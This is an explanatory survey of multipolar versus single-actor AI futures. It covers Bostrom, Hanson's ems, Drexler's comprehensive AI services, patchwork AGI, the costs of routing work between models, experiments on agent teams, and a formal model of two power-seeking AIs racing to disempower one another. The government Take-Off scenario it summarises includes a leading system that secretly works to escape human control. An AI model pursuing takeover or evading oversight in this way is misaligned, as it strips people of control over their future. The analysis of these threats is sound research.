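# Multipolar futures with specialised AI systems, and the risks of the period in which AI overtakes people

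## What is a multipolar future, and what is the transition period?

A multipolar future is one in which several independent actors keep enough power that none of them can dictate to the rest. The actors may be states, companies or AI systems. The opposite is a singleton, or unipolar outcome, in which one decision-maker makes the final decision on everything important. Before reaching either outcome, the world has to go through a transition period, the years in which AI overtakes people in one field after another. Writers on AI safety and long-run strategy treat this period as a source of danger in its own right.

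An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A general system can do most kinds of cognitive task, while developers build or tune a specialised system for one bounded kind, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likens AlphaFold to an expert system for proteins and notes that its approach does not transfer easily to sciences with much less data. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend.

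### One decision-maker or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. Less obviously, so would a world in which every advanced culture had come to hold the same basic goals, or one in which everybody followed a single moral code that told them to favour others who followed it.

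Bostrom also wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many different agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A world with many agents can therefore be either a singleton or multipolar, depending on whether there is something above the agents that can settle their conflicts and that they cannot remove.

He thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run, because societies had grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and because a single group might one day gain a decisive lead through AI or another technology. He thought a singleton could end arms races, but people living under a bad one would have no neighbouring state to flee to or learn from, and with good enough surveillance such a regime might last for ever.

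In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the alternative, a multipolar scenario in which no single agent takes over the world. This is harder to analyse because the outcome depends on how the agents interact as well as on what each wants. Bostrom worked through a case with cheap machine substitutes for human workers, light regulation and secure property rights. In this case, wages fall to roughly the price of the substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to live. Owners of capital, which includes the AI, collect nearly all of a very large income. Digital minds may multiply until resources run short. At the extreme, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he imagined a "Disneyland with no children", a technologically magnificent society with no conscious beings in it.

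The first detailed picture of such an economy came twenty years earlier, in the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson supposed that engineers learn to model brain cells and synapses before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. They could then copy a whole brain into software without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can port a program to a new machine. Hanson called the result an upload, and later an em, short for emulation.

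Most of the consequences in his scenario follow from how easy uploads are to copy. Take an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She may agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. If a few lawyers like her agree and nobody stops them, they keep copying themselves until the wage drops to the lowest that any one of them will accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers are copies of one person. Wages fall for ordinary humans too, though total wealth rises. Lenders prefer to finance capable minds that will work for little, so the population's values shift quickly towards the values of those minds.

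How biological humans fare depends on what they own. Hanson argued that people with diversified shares could stop working and still grow richer, and that governments would do better to tax uploads than to ban them. He expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which he said broke a taboo by letting robots dominate the world. A reply on Econlib (2016) objected that this was a strange use of language, because on his own account humans live very well and uploads dominate them no more than rank-and-file workers dominate shareholders. This is a fair reading of Hanson, but it relies heavily on property law continuing to bind workers who vastly outnumber the owners. Hanson expected the law to hold because uploads would be socially integrated with humans. He wrote that short people do not rise up and kill the tall, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because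 they cannot know which group would be next. He thought revolt much more likely if society kept uploads apart or treated them as property.

Later accounts replace emulated people with software. Notable examples are Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, in which general intelligence is a growing collection of bounded services, and patchwork AGI, in which general ability first appears in a network of complementary agents.

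### Systems, models and owners

Hanson's economy has an enormous population with very little variety. He thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. He told Gizmodo that if you train one upload to be a good lawyer, you can make a billion good lawyers. It therefore matters whether one counts the running systems, the models they are copies of, or the people and firms that control them, because these numbers can change independently.

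Ten thousand copies of one model, all owned by one company, run as separate systems, but they share any flaws the model has, and one board of directors can redirect or stop them all. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and no single company controls every copy.

| Arrangement | Running systems | Models | Controllers |
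|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs 10,000 copies of one model | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 firms each run the same open-weight model | 1,000 or more | 1, until firms alter it | 1,000 |
| One company sells 50 specialised models | Many | 50 | 1 |
| Hanson's upload economy | Billions | A few dozen originals | Each copy, or each family of copies |

A world is multipolar when control of its AI systems is divided among several actors, however many models they use. The number of models still matters, because systems that share a model, its training data or a supplier can all fail at once, which is known as correlated failure. For example, a defect in one model could affect a thousand rival firms if they all run it.

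The last row is awkward because uploads act for themselves. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he thought some would centralise their decisions about copying to keep their prices up. If owners lost control of their AI systems, ten thousand copies of a system might likewise behave as one actor or as thousands, and the number of poles in the world would depend on which they did.

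### When the transition starts and ends

The transition period starts when AI begins to outperform people in fields that confer power, and ends when institutions and defences have adapted or it is settled who has control. Both the start and the end are open to dispute.

The start of the transition period is hard to pinpoint, partly because machines do not take over work all at once. The growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has no clear point at which the transition begins. Expensive machines at first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and they complement human labour, so wages rise. Eventually computers do most jobs, the effect of replacing human labour can dominate, and wages fall.

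Other writers have looked for a threshold, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* collects several for "transformative" AI. One is met when AI accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of world wages. Another is met when AI systems drive enough scientific discovery to cause a change comparable to an industrial revolution. A third is met when AI causes irreversible changes in power or security, for example through autonomous weapons or ubiquitous surveillance. These thresholds could be crossed many years apart. An army could gain a decisive advantage from AI while nearly everyone still had a job, and a definition based on wages would then date the transition too late to be useful.

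The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. The term has no agreed definition, and AI could transform society well before AGI arrives. If the transition is defined by AI overtaking people in fields that confer power, it has probably begun. The office reports that AI already surpasses experts in certain domains and has transformed software development and cybersecurity.

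The end of the transition is harder to date because it can come in two ways. First, institutions may catch up, though Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the challenges will arrive much faster than human institutions are designed to handle. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these challenges, but others will arrive before it does. Adaptation may also be uneven, with computer security recovering years before labour markets do. Second, who or what is in control may be settled, possibly abruptly. A permanent singleton of the kind Bostrom described would end the transition whether or not anybody had adapted.

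### How scenario writers combine the variables

Speed of progress, degree of specialisation and concentration of control can combine in many ways. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios with short timelines lean towards a unipolar outcome. Three published sets of scenarios give more attention to decentralised futures, and they treat specialisation quite differently.

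*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among competitors. Progress is fast if automated research leads to autonomous, general-purpose agents, and gradual if it plateaus and gives way to "narrower, application-specific systems". Because this scheme ties specialisation to gradual progress, a world in which specialised systems improve very quickly does not fit easily into it.

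The scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) are less tidy than the grid, and specialised AI appears in them both with dispersed control and with an oligopoly. In Plateau, large training runs disappoint, and small models tuned to particular languages and communities spread. This scenario has one calm ending and another in which an open-weight company matches the leader's breakthrough within four months, outsiders remove its model's safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small firms and local governments. In Big AI, specialised agents transform coding, finance and drug discovery while a handful of American companies own nearly everything. The remaining scenarios (Arms Race, Diplomacy and Take-off) deal mainly with rivalry between states and with self-improving AI.

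Özcan and colleagues concede that the axes are not precisely defined. The horizontal axis measures concentration among developers, not the number of distinct models in use or copies running. The Plateau scenario, in which progress stalls by late 2026 and agents lose track of long tasks, also fits recent evidence poorly. The Government Office for Science, citing figures from the evaluator METR, reports that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

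The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, treats specialisation as something society might choose. Its *AI Pathways*, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describes two futures up to 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, developers scale up controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that have limited agency and leave judgement to people. The hope is that such tools can deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The d/acc pathway (for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration) relies on bottom-up coordination, privacy-preserving infrastructure and technologies that favour defence. It mainly concerns who holds the technology and what they use it for, and it would work with either general or specialised systems.

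The Foresight Institute presents each pathway as plausible only under specific conditions, not as a forecast. The hardest condition for Tool AI is that developers show restraint. A member of the project, replying to a comment on the launch post, said the experts they consulted had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later with better preparation. Developers have since made agents their main product, so the pathway would now require them to reverse course.

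The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios for 2030 and scores each from 1 to 5 on six variables: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. A score of 1 for distribution and access means a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, and a score of 5 means many compete there.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Who leads in 2030 |
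|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | The US, by a narrow margin over China |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Many companies and nations, with open-weight models close behind closed ones |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several US companies |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two US companies |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | One US public-private partnership, with China catching up |

In the scenarios, control is widely dispersed only where progress has slowed. None combines a capability score above 1 with a distribution score above 3, so none has many actors with very powerful AI. The office reasons that high capability would probably have come from leading companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, which would then control access. That is plausible, but it assumes what is in dispute. The Take-Off scenario is also less unipolar than its score suggests. One partnership directs millions of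 AI workers, but it is in an arms race with China, and its leading system secretly works to escape human control.

Specialised systems get little attention in the scenarios. The capability scores describe only the most capable general-purpose systems, and narrower ones are covered mainly under adoption. In four of the scenarios, teams of agents plan, delegate and check one another's work, and in Take-Off, agents coordinate too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee directly. None of the five covers the possibility that a collection of specialised systems could itself be the frontier. The office leaves out UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against the scenarios, and it gives no probabilities.

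As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the lead in AI, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Developers now run agents in large teams, often as many copies of a single model. The world therefore has a vast number of running systems but far fewer models, and only a handful of companies control the models at the frontier.

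## Can many specialised AI systems match one general system?

Several rival companies could keep the world multipolar even if all of them sold general models. A future built on specialised systems also requires the specialists to compete with a general model that can attempt every task. If that model did every job better and more cheaply, buyers would have little reason to keep the specialists.

### Intelligence as a set of services

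In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) set out a model he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He thought researchers had based their picture of superintelligence on an idealised human decision-maker, a single mind that acts to achieve its goals. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems, what the systems do, and what they make possible.

The basic unit in his model is a service, which performs a bounded task such as language translation. A translation system might become far better than any human translator, and might need a great deal of knowledge about the world to do so, but its task still ends when it delivers the text.

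AI research also consists of tasks, so services can gradually take it over. This speeds up progress in AI, and each improvement helps with the next. In older accounts of an intelligence explosion, a single agent repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. In CAIS, improvement comes from a distributed development process, and no system has to modify itself. People can set the goals and monitor the results without slowing the basic research.

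If a collection of specialised services can build a new service for any task, it can eventually do whatever a general agent could do, even though no single service can. It can also build agents that pursue goals. Drexler thought such agents would offer customers little that bounded services did not already supply. He still expected them to become easier to build, but thought that by then the world would already have superintelligent services that could help contain them. He also warned that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

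He revisited the services model in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. He had expected separate systems for separate services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still described the industry well, because developers were using extra training and prompts to fit general models to particular roles, and the models' general ability made this specialisation easier.

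He also conceded that language models had considerably weakened his 2019 argument that packing every ability into one agent would be more complicated than composing services, though he did not think they settled the question. General agents now looked easier to achieve than he had supposed, and he thought developers would probably build them. A language model without goals of its own could also easily play the role of an agent that had them.

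The change matters for a multipolar future. In the original account, a translation service and a coding service could come from different makers and fail in different ways. If both are the same general model with different instructions, they still do specialised work, but they have the same owner and the same flaws.

### Tools, agents and jobs that are hard to split

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen had already argued that companies that restricted their AI to giving advice would lose to competitors that let it act. An agent can act directly, without the delay and expense of waiting for a person to act on its answers. Gwern also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because deciding which data to gather or which calculation to run next is a kind of action, and a system that learns to make these choices well will improve faster.

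The market's turn to agents largely supports Gwern's argument about autonomy. Much of this turn is still compatible with CAIS. A coding agent that works on a bug for a day and then stops has a lot of freedom within a bounded task, and Drexler counted agents among the services. The main dispute is whether competition also favours agents with open-ended goals that persist from one task to the next. A trading firm gains from software that acts in milliseconds without human approval, but not obviously from software that decides for itself what the firm's goals should be. I would not rely on this distinction holding by itself, though, because assignments can get longer and vaguer until a task such as running a product line for a year is only nominally bounded.

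Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, wrote in 2019 that he thought its ideas were important but was sceptical of many of its conclusions. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), he developed a related objection using the example of a chief executive. Running a company takes years and requires many skills at once, so developers cannot collect thousands of practice runs to train on. A system that did the job well would have to apply what it had learned from other tasks, which favours broad systems over narrow ones.

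Specialised services still need a coordinator with general ability. A defender of services can answer that human chief executives rely on separate departments for law, accounts and engineering. But somebody still has to notice when a legal problem changes the engineering plan, which requires understanding both.

Experience since 2019 also favours general models. General language models have taken over much of the work in translation, summarising and coding, which once seemed to need separate systems. Specialised systems compete better where the data are unlike ordinary text, as with AlphaFold and protein structures.

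### General ability spread across a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea of distributed intelligence and applied it to language-model agents. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that a network of these agents becomes generally capable before any single agent does. The paper mainly proposes safeguards for markets in which such agents trade.

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and their scaffolding, the surrounding program that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding that helps an agent in one field can make it worse in others, so agents tend to specialise even when they share a model.

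In their example, a client wants a financial report that no single agent can produce. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. The example illustrates delegation well, but it is weaker evidence that the group has a new kind of ability, because a general agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all of this work itself.

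Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange work. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol are shared standards that help agents find tools and other agents and pass tasks along. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, the network could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

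General ability might therefore build up slowly, or it might arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can find and buy one another's skills. The network could also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire them only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

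Nobody would launch a patchwork AGI as a product, so it could be hard to notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also map which agents interact and watch for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. This monitoring would require records from many competing companies.

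Another problem with the proposed test is that a network might solve a task that each member failed alone simply because it made more attempts or used more computing power. To show that the combination matters, researchers have to compare the network with a single agent given the same resources.

The premise that individual agents are weak has also quickly become outdated. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but leading models were well past that by early 2026, according to METR's figures. As individual agents improve, fewer tasks need a network of them. But the economic argument for specialists does not depend on this premise, because a model that can do everything may still cost too much for routine work.

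### What it costs to use the best model for everything

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, and that businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. A business can use both with a router, a program that decides which model handles each task.

Suppose, using invented prices, that a frontier model costs $1 per task and gets every task right. A specialist costs 5 cents per task, and the router that chooses between them costs half a cent per decision. For 1,000 tasks, the frontier model alone costs $1,000. If the router sends 900 tasks to the specialist, the business pays $45 for those, $100 for the other 100 and $5 for the routing, or $150 in total.

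If 5% of the tasks sent to the specialist are too hard for it, 45 tasks will fail, and the consequences depend on whether anyone notices the failures.

| Arrangement | Total cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| The frontier model does everything | $1,000 |
| The specialist does 900 tasks and never fails | $150 |
| The specialist fails 45 times, and the frontier model redoes those tasks | $195 |
| The 45 failures go unnoticed and cost $10 each | $600 |
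| The 45 failures go unnoticed and cost $50 each | $2,400 |

The third row includes no cost for checking. In general, the saving per task is *q*(*F* − *s*) − *r* − *qmL*, where *q* is the share of tasks that go to the specialist, *F* and *s* are the prices of the frontier model and the specialist, *r* is the price of routing, *m* is the specialist's failure rate and *L* is the loss from each failure. With these numbers, routing stops saving money when an unnoticed failure costs more than about $19. Routing makes sense for sorting customer emails, where mistakes cost little, but much less so for checking drug doses.

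Falling prices change this calculation. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that is much steeper than the average rate.

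If every price in the example fell 13-fold, the specialist would still be 20 times cheaper than the frontier model. But the saving on 1,000 tasks would shrink from $850 to about $65, and routing would lose money if an unnoticed failure cost more than about $1.45. Cheaper computing does not in itself reduce the harm from a wrong answer. Falling prices therefore weaken the case for risking a less capable model, even if specialists keep their relative price advantage.

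However, Epoch AI's estimate is for the cost of a fixed level of performance. The latest frontier model may not get cheaper, and businesses may give it longer and more expensive tasks. Routing easier tasks to a cheaper model could therefore remain worthwhile for years, but that model could be a small general one instead of a specialist. Tomašev and colleagues argue that custom specialists may still be slightly cheaper than inexpensive frontier models. That small saving has to cover the cost of building and maintaining the specialist, so the argument is strongest for tasks that a business repeats in very large numbers. Some buyers will also want specialists for other reasons, such as speed or keeping data on their own machines.

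### Where teams of agents gain and lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive experiment on agent teams. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and teams had the same maximum number of reasoning steps as single agents.

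The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. The table gives each team's result as a percentage change from the single agent's success rate.

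| Test | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents (−0.3%), but the results varied greatly by task. In financial analysis, agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time, and an orchestrator could then combine the findings. The Minecraft tasks required a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

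Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust result, and it held in 94% of the model and test combinations for software and command-line tasks. The threshold is still a rough guide, since debating teams made a small gain on office tasks where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. If the pattern holds for newer models, teams will help less on any particular task as individual agents improve, and they will be most useful on tasks that are still difficult.

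Errors spread differently depending on a team's structure. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, taking a single agent as 1. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the ratios for how often whole tasks failed were only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The independent teams were also at an unusual disadvantage because they could not vote on an answer.

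Coordination also uses extra tokens, the small units of text that models process. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, and five times as many as a hybrid. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares this overhead to familiar problems in computer networks, such as conflicting versions of the same information and delays caused by the slowest member.

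Two later papers examined whether teams gain from working together or just from doing more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that passing information through a message cannot add to it. An agent that uses all its material perfectly therefore gains nothing from dividing it among a team. By the same argument, teams should become competitive when there is too much material for one agent to use well.

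Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies covering 516 team configurations. Many researchers had compared a team, which makes many attempts, with one attempt by a single model. A fairer comparison lets the single model answer several times and takes the most common answer. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat one attempt, the team's advantage disappeared under this comparison. In results from Choi and colleagues, for example, one attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a simple vote on the five answers given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

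Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these figures do not show how often teams help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also identifies three conditions under which communication can help: when agents hold different evidence, when an outside check can accept good changes and reject bad ones, and when different models make different mistakes.

Giving agents different evidence is not enough if they fail to share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose between four candidates. Every copy saw the same four criteria favouring a wrong candidate, plus two of the six criteria favouring the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. All five copies disclosed everything they knew in only 6% of cases.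 On a general knowledge test, every copy agreed on a wrong answer after debate for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

Better communication can make a team of agents more effective. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the same problem in parallel and write short notes to a shared hub about what they had found or ruled out. Other agents could then retrieve the details from the hub. On a difficult web-search test, one agent using DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 56.2%. Two agents in a conventional team, with a coordinator to plan the work and merge the results, scored 59.0%, and two agents with the hub scored 71.2%.

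The hub used an additional model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, and the main comparison did not include a single agent with twice the budget. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of team suggests that the notes helped. It also fits the condition about different evidence, because two copies that start with the same question will visit different web pages, and each will soon have information that the other lacks.

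### Different models or more copies

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on research about scientific communities and expect breakthroughs to come more from diverse groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent agent. A group whose members think differently searches more widely, because one member may make progress where another is stuck. It is also less likely to settle on an answer too soon. For example, when most researchers thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, a few dissenters kept alive the correct theory that bacteria were responsible. A group can also include cautious and adventurous members, while a single researcher finds it hard to be both.

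They do not think current general models provide this kind of diversity internally. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text to a few of the model's internal parts. Developers train those parts together for the same objective, so the parts tend to share blind spots. Asking a model to criticise its own answer has a similar weakness, because it will probably miss errors that come from gaps in its training data.

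Singer and Garzino Demo nevertheless count different prompts as a useful source of diversity, along with randomness and differences in training or architecture. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate the effects of these sources. The researchers used three small models from different developers on seven tests and varied the models, the personas in their prompts, and the number of agents. The results below are for teams of agents that voted on their answers.

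| Members of the team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any team size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model with different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Personas alone barely raised the best accuracy, though they helped considerably when the models also differed. Yang and colleagues explain this by counting effective channels, meaning independent sources of useful information. Adding an agent helps only if it adds a channel, and two agents that reason in the same way provide only one between them. In the paper's simplified model, each new channel has a chance *α* of supplying a missing piece of evidence, so after *K* channels the remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*K*</sup> of the initial uncertainty. If *α* is 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% of the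 uncertainty and eight leave less than 6%.

The comparison somewhat favours mixed teams. The score for identical agents is averaged over the three models, so a mixed team may do better partly because it includes the strongest one. Kim and colleagues found much less benefit when they mixed larger models on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model, while decentralised ones gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Hu and colleagues saw faster gains from adding different models than from adding copies, but some of the models they added were also much stronger than the first.

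These experiments provide little evidence about specialists in Drexler's sense, because nearly all the agents were general models with different roles, tools or training, and the largest teams had 16 members. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect the overhead of coordinating AI agents to be manageable and often negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the losses that Kim and colleagues measured.

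OpenAI has since used a far larger team of agents. In September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. The proof, which a computer checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

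The result shows that a very large team can succeed at the frontier of research, but not that it succeeded because its members differed from one another. All the agents belonged to OpenAI and may well have been copies of one model. Mathematics suits many copies unusually well, because a computer can reject faulty proofs and only one attempt has to succeed. If each of 10,000 attempts had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed over 99% of the time. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and all 10,000 could fail if every copy had the same blind spot.

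The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the agents contributed less of the original idea and more of the labour of carrying it out, which is where extra copies are most likely to help.

A fair test would give the same problem and the same amount of computing power to isolated copies of one general model, copies that communicate, and a team of models from different developers. If the mixed team did best, rival companies would have a reason to combine their systems. If the copies did just as well, a company with one good general model and enough computers could build an equally capable team by itself.

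## Will power stay spread among several AI systems and their owners?

The world could have several strong AI developers for years and still end up with one in charge. Much depends on how far ahead the leader is and how quickly it could turn its lead into control. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition and tightens it by requiring the leader to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Under the tighter definition, a country with far better weapons than anyone else would not qualify if a rival's nuclear submarines could retaliate.

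### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the question as a race between two AIs in their Lag-Attack-Defense model. They circulated the model in a draft for comment, which does not seem to have appeared in a journal. In the model, both AIs are general, plan strategically, seek power and act without human control. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet put up a defence.

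The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time (*T*) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is free to act and able to plan an attack or a defence. The lag (*L*) is how much later the second AI starts its takeoff. Attack time (*A*) and defence time (*D*) are how long an AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

Suppose two AIs each need time *T* for takeoff, and the second starts *L* after the first. If the first then needs time *A* to attack, it can strike at *T* + *A*. If the second needs time *D* to build a defence, it is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The first AI prevails if *T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*, so it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. For example, if an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the second AI's defence is ready 25 days after the first finishes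 takeoff. That is five days before the attack arrives, so both survive.

This result is surprising because arguments about whether one AI will dominate have often depended on how fast takeoff will be. But it holds only if both AIs take off equally fast. If the first needs 60 days to take off and the second needs 40, perhaps because the second's developers copied the first one's methods, the second makes up 20 days, so the lag in the formula must be 20 days shorter.

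The rule also favours the attacker. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for the first AI to win.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of turning guesses about them into probabilities. The simpler one only ranks the three times by length. The first AI is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, attacks that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks.

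| Longest time | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0.90 | One winner |
| Defence | 0.02 | One winner |
| Attack | 0.08 | Depends on the exact times |

The chance of a single winner is then at least 0.92. Nearly all of that probability comes from assuming that the lag is much longer than an attack, so the example illustrates the method and is not a forecast.

The other way is to give each quantity a probability distribution. Here the lag (*L*), attack (*A*) and defence (*D*) keep their earlier averages of 15, 30 and 10 days, but vary independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of 3 days. The first AI wins if *L* + *D* − *A* is above zero. That sum has an average of 15 + 10 − 30 = −5 days and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2 days. Zero is 0.96 standard deviations above the average, so the first AI wins about 17% of the time.

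| Lag | Attack | Defence | Standard deviation of each | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 30 days | 10 days | 3 days | 17% |
| 20 days | 30 days | 10 days | 3 days | 50% |
| 25 days | 30 days | 10 days | 3 days | 83% |
| 15 days | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days | 39% |
| 15 days | 15 days | 5 days | 3 days | 83% |

Ten extra days of lag raise the leader's chance from 17% to 83%. In the last row, the lag is unchanged but both AIs plan twice as fast, which helps the leader as much as the ten extra days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the reverse case, in which slowing both sides helps the defender. With an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the attacker just wins, because the defender needs 101 in total. If scarce resources make attack and defence both take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, the attacker needs 150 and the defender needs only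 126, including the lag, so the defender wins.

### What changes when the assumptions do

In the basic model, the first AI always attacks, the second always defends, each knows its role, and there are no other AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax these four assumptions in turn.

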